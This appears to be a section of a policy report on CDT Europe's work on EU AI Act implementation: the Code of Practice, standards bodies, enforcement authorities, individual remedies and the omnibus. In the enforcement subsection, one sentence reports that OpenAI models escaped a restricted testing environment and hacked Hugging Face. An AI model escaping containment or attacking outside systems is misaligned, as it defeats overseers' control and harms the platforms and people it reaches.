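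CDT Europe published a reaction on 11 July, according to ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance*. The Code partly met the demands CDT Europe had made in March. Discrimination and privacy did not return to the compulsory list, and the provider still decides whether they meet the Act's definition of a systemic risk. But a provider that ignores them now breaks the Code, and the AI Office can ask how it reached its conclusion. CDT Europe cannot take sole credit for the change, since the Act's negotiators and many other groups had asked for it too.

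Andrews' *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the lobby group CCIA Europe found the Code too prescriptive, while several members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They also objected that Parliament had not been consulted, although most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft. The Commission and the member states endorsed the Code anyway. Most of the large American developers signed it in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

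CDT Europe's request on sexual abuse imagery had more success through the ban that legislators added to Article 5 in 2026. But that ban applies to AI systems and does not require a model's developer to assess the risk before release.

### How a standard gets its legal force

CDT Europe's main argument about standards, also in its March 2025 paper, rests on Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT Europe found it "perplexing" that such a failure could disqualify a standard but not the Code. The comparison is fair, although Article 41 allows the Commission to act without requiring it to. The Commission could similarly have written common rules itself if the AI Office had found the Code inadequate.

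The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas covered by the Commission's request for AI standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Experts who join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies write the drafts. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where outsiders can comment, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission reviews the finished standard before publishing the reference that triggers the presumption of conformity. Parliament and the member states can still object after that.

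Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers but do not write or vote. They examined whether an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The European Commission decided that it could not, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk generally concerns an organisation's own objectives, whereas in the Act it means harm to people's health, safety or rights. A company could therefore follow the ISO standard carefully and still pay too little attention to the people its software rejects.

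### Who writes the standards

Most civil society groups lack the resources that companies have to send staff to years of technical meetings. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). Civil society accounted for 9% (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Bias baked in*, 2025).

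The European Commission points to a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible. If the 24 consultants in the first count called themselves independent, the share of company representatives would fall to 38%, leaving 62% for everyone else. Companies' actual share therefore depends largely on who pays the consultants, which the public cannot check because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

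Writing standards requires industry expertise, as the Commission argues, because a standard that engineers cannot apply would not protect anyone. But whether an error rate is acceptable for a minority group is a question of fairness as well as engineering, and a committee that works by consensus tends to favour members who can attend every meeting.

Several groups do take part in JTC 21. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The Commission also names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active participants. In 2026 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency signed an agreement with CEN and CENELEC to contribute its research to JTC 21.

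CDT Europe does not appear to have done committee work of this kind. Its contribution has been the Article 41 argument and the point in the joint letter that a code mentioning fundamental rights only for information would be a poor model for later standards. One of its funders, the European AI & Society Fund, has paid for committee work elsewhere. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* records that the fund financed a task force of nine consumer experts on AI. Staying out was probably a sensible use of staff for an organisation of CDT Europe's size, but it left the detailed choices about bias testing to others.

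### Faster drafting and the Ombudsman's inquiry

After the missed deadlines, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 because companies needed the standards sooner than the usual process would have delivered them. They assigned small drafting groups to finish the most delayed standards and allowed publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual second vote. This mainly disadvantaged organisations with only one or two experts, which had fewer chances to correct a draft.

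A year later, on 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

Corporate Europe Observatory had meanwhile complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of its meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

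The legal dispute was about when a standard becomes part of EU law. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission replied that this applies only once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, and that drafts and minutes remain protected because of the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In the April letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to the drafting. The Commission's position is legally tenable, but it lets outsiders see who shaped a standard only after the main choices have been made, if at all.

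Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

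The Commission has not used Article 41 so far. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. If it writes common specifications, the Act requires it to consult the Advisory Forum, which Lazaro Cabrera now co-chairs.

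## National authorities, complaints and remedies

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, and many governments were late in appointing them. CDT Europe has campaigned against the delay, but its more distinctive work concerns what people can do after an AI system has harmed them.

### Who can demand and order what

A market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation and data sets, monitor systems remotely, require corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. It can inspect the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess conformity and the documents and data have proved insufficient. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes even this limited power as excessive in most cases, because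 code can change continuously and most authorities would struggle to interpret it. With hiring software, an inspector would often learn more from test results broken down by sex and age than from the code.

An equality body or another fundamental rights authority can request a company's documents only if it needs them to carry out its own mandate. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were breached, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The fundamental rights authority cannot fine a provider under the Act or take a product off the market.

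For general-purpose models, the AI Office can request information, evaluate models, have them restricted or withdrawn, and seek fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains that national authorities can ask the office to act, companies that build on a model can lodge complaints, and the Act's scientific panel can send alerts, but it lists no such route for ordinary users.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews was calling incidents at AI laboratories the "first enforcement test" in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In one incident in July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the Act generally exempts testing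 before release, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted. As of early December, neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced a fine or a corrective order under the Act.

### The missed deadline

Member states had to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Twelve had a pending law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. The number with both has probably risen since, as Poland's lower house had passed its law six days before the count. All 27 had named their fundamental rights authorities, which was easier because most of those bodies already existed.

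By contrast, CMS puts the number of market surveillance authorities across the EU at about 2,000. That figure includes existing regulators of products such as toys, lifts and fertilisers, which will also have to check any AI inside those products. One of them is Greece's recycling agency. Greece could therefore appear on the list while job applicants there had nowhere to complain about hiring software.

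The governments that have chosen their authorities took very different approaches. Cyprus gave all the tasks to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Hungary appointed its minister for enterprise development, although the Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial.

On 23 September 2025, seven weeks after the deadline, CDT Europe and 30 other organisations published an open letter to Virkkunen and the EU's heads of state and government, according to EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025). In the letter, hosted by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, the signatories said that talk of postponing the Act made governments reluctant to pass laws that might soon need changing, and that the resulting lack of authorities then became an argument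 for postponement. They asked the Commission to press governments and not to reopen the Act, and asked governments to pass their laws by the end of the year.

The letter's diagnosis was largely right, since legislators later cited delays in national governance as a reason for the omnibus. But the signatories overstated one consequence when they wrote that the duties for general-purpose models could not be enforced, because the AI Office enforces those duties, not national authorities. The letter had little visible effect. Italy's law entered into force in October, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January, but most governments missed the new target too, and the Commission proposed the omnibus within two months.

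CDT Europe had raised a related question before the deadline, in a panel on 23 May 2025 at CPDP, an annual data protection conference in Brussels. Lazaro Cabrera moderated, and two academics spoke. According to CPDP's *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms*, the panel's questions included whether market surveillance authorities should treat complaints about AI as data protection authorities treat complaints under the GDPR. A data protection authority must look into each complaint, report back to the complainant and defend its decision in court if the complainant appeals. A market surveillance authority traditionally tests products such as toys or power drills and treats a complaint as a tip.

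CDT Europe's panel description presented data protection authorities as strong contenders for the new role. Many governments have preferred telecoms regulators. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) lists nine countries that have given telecoms regulators enforcement powers or plan to. These regulators may well have better engineers, but they will have to learn how to handle complaints from people who say that software has treated them unfairly.

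### One refused job application

The Act gives individuals few remedies because its drafters assumed that other EU laws already provided them. CDT Europe tested that assumption in its research, and Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) call it misguided in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*. They examine the other laws and find practical obstacles in each.

Suppose a woman applies for a job after four years at home with her children. The employer's software scores every application, and a recruiter opens only those above 60 points. She scores 52 and gets a rejection the same evening. She does not know her score, or that the software deducts points for gaps in employment, which women have more often than men.

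**The AI Act.** Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the authority does not have to investigate or reply, and that the Act provides for no court to review how it handles the complaint. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so before then a rejected job applicant could complain only about a breach of a rule already in force, such as the ban on emotion recognition if hiring software had analysed her face in a video interview. Even a successful complaint would lead to a correction or a fine, not to compensation or a second look at her application. Sacchetto and Carrer (2026), in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, recommend a transparent, standardised national complaints procedure that draws on experience with the GDPR.

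Article 86 lets her ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to high-risk systems, so she probably cannot use it before December 2027 either. The employer might truthfully answer that her work history had kept her score below the threshold. She would then know which factor to examine, but not how the software had treated everyone else. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that scholars have found ways to read the right more narrowly than legislators intended.

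The GDPR applies now and offers her more. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, but under the main ones she can still ask for human review and contest the result. The employer may argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because a recruiter sent the refusal. The Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. She can also request information about the logic of the decision, complain to a data protection authority and sue for compensation, including for non-material harm.

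Her first difficulty would be what Lazaro Cabrera and Maier call "the problem of many hands". The employer, the software company and the developer of the underlying model may each argue that another was responsible. Her second would be proving that the software disadvantages women, because her own file shows only how it treated her.

The Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22 in a second omnibus, on data law. CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations, warned that companies could then automate decisions whenever they judged it necessary, even if other options existed. It also warned that people who objected would have to prove that the conditions were not met.

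Equality law best fits her grievance. A deduction for career gaps looks neutral but puts women at a disadvantage, which is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Suppose 200 women and 200 men applied, and the software let through 60 of the women (30%) and 100 of the men (50%). With those figures she could probably establish a preliminary case. The employer would then have to prove that penalising gaps was an appropriate and necessary way to find good planners.

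An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool discriminated against her may not have the figures to show it. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that EU equality law did not entitle a rejected applicant in Germany to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it. The AI Act could help from December 2027. Providers of high-risk hiring tools will have to document how they examined their data for bias, and an equality body will be able to request those documents. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier oppose loosening the documentation and registration requirements partly for this reason. They also note that equality law focuses on individual redress. A court might compensate one applicant while the software company went on selling the same product to 50 other employers.

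**Collective actions.** The Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations sue companies that break certain EU laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR. Such an action would suit a flaw that affects hundreds of people in the same way, but the directive protects consumers, and a job applicant probably doesn't count as one. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier observe that even for consumers, these actions are expensive and hard to fund. More generally, according to the blog Transformative Private Law, people disadvantaged as a group by a model can go uncompensated, partly because they must first recognise themselves as victims and opt in. The GDPR separately allows a non-profit to represent the applicant if she gives it a mandate.

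The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for the harm their defective products cause, whether or not they were at fault. The harm must be an injury, including medically recognised psychological injury, or damage to property or data. Discrimination or a lost salary does not count by itself, so the applicant would probably have no claim. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier identify two further weaknesses: a court can order the company to disclose evidence only after the claimant has sued, and each country decides whether to compensate non-material harm.

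The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let potential claimants obtain evidence before going to court. In early 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it expected no progress in the negotiations (Euronews, 2025), and it withdrew the text later that year. The withdrawal strengthens CDT Europe's argument because, according to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, legislators had used the liability proposal to justify the AI Act's limited remedies.

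They want lawmakers to reverse the burden of proof in cases involving AI, strengthen collective actions and give enforcers enough staff. A general reversal would be hard on an employer with thousands of applicants, since anyone it turned down could make it defend its software in court. Earlier access to evidence would be a smaller change and might achieve more. If a rejected applicant could obtain the pass rates for women and men before suing, existing equality law would provide most of the other help the applicant needs.

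The debate over liability has since resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Uuk reported in October that other members had proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act.

### The arguments over the omnibus

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier published their article on 18 March 2026, shortly before Parliament and the Council began negotiating the omnibus. They complained that none of the proposals improved remedies, and they asked lawmakers to apply the high-risk rules promptly, protect sensitive data better and close loopholes. CDT Europe had already criticised the process in a December 2025 brief, which CCBE cites on the lack of impact assessments and on unrepresentative stakeholder meetings before the proposal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus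 is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) supports the point about impact assessments and describes the savings estimates as overly simplistic and one-sided.

The main argument for delay was that the standards were missing. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls the omnibus a "necessary pause" and asks for further simplification. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites scholars who fear that compliance duties could slow innovation and the use of AI.

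Industry had a strong argument for delaying duties that depend on a technical standard, because a company cannot easily show that its data are good enough before anyone has defined "good enough". But an employer can tell an applicant that software assessed her without waiting for a standard. The EU's data protection authorities made a similar point in an opinion that CCBE quotes, inviting legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Legislators instead postponed the high-risk duties together.

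The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register a system when they relied on the Article 6(3) exception, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. CCBE objected that a tool for sorting court files may look procedural but still affect when and how a judge decides. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC also asked legislators to keep the duty. CDT Europe went further and opposed the compromise texts that kept registration but left out key information. The critics had the better argument, because a provider must document its reasoning anyway and a public entry adds little work. The final law kept registration in the shortened form that CDT Europe had opposed.

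The dispute over sensitive data was more evenly balanced. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnicity to correct bias where strictly necessary. The Commission proposed extending this permission to other providers and deployers and lowering the test to "necessary", according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the example of checking whether a hiring tool ranks CVs differently by race. Such checks are valuable and require some information about race, but they also give more companies a reason to hold data that could do serious harm if leaked. CDT Europe's request for stronger safeguards addresses that risk without ruling out the checks. The final law extends the permission to more companies.

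Critics disagreed about the outcome of the omnibus. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), in *AI Omnibus* (2026), welcomed the rejection of some of the most dangerous changes but still saw a rollback of fundamental rights. In Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint appeal, nine organisations, not including CDT Europe, asked legislators to vote the deal down. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes were largely cosmetic. The omnibus appears to have left the complaint and explanation rights in Articles 85 and 86 as weak as before.

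### What civil society can do in enforcement

A non-profit can file an Article 85 complaint itself, which suits cases like the warehouse job, where no single applicant can see the pattern. For example, it could send the employer pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and compare the results. The same evidence could support a discrimination claim.

*Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a report for the European AI & Society Fund, recommended that groups search the EU database for systems that providers had wrongly exempted, prepare test cases and press authorities to give complainants feedback. The shorter registration entries will make the search harder. Test cases need money and litigation experience, and the report urged funders to pay for several. CDT Europe does not appear to have filed a complaint or brought a case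 under the Act so far, but its legal research would be useful to groups that do.

Seats on the Advisory Forum offer a different kind of influence, but they came late. Applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, CDT Europe, 29 other organisations and several individuals wrote to the AI Office to ask why nothing had happened. They argued in the letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, that without the forum, influence depended on contacts in Brussels, which groups representing the people most affected by AI often lack. CDT Europe has such contacts, so it was arguing partly on behalf of groups that don't.

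The Commission announced the Advisory Forum's 174 members on 1 June, chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). By then the omnibus negotiations were over and the draft guidelines on high-risk systems were already out. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) notes that only 36 members represent organisations registered as non-profits, although the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Lazaro Cabrera's election as co-chair gives CDT Europe more say than one seat in 174 would. The forum can set up sub-groups on particular questions and must publish an annual report, and the Commission must consult it when preparing new requests for standards.
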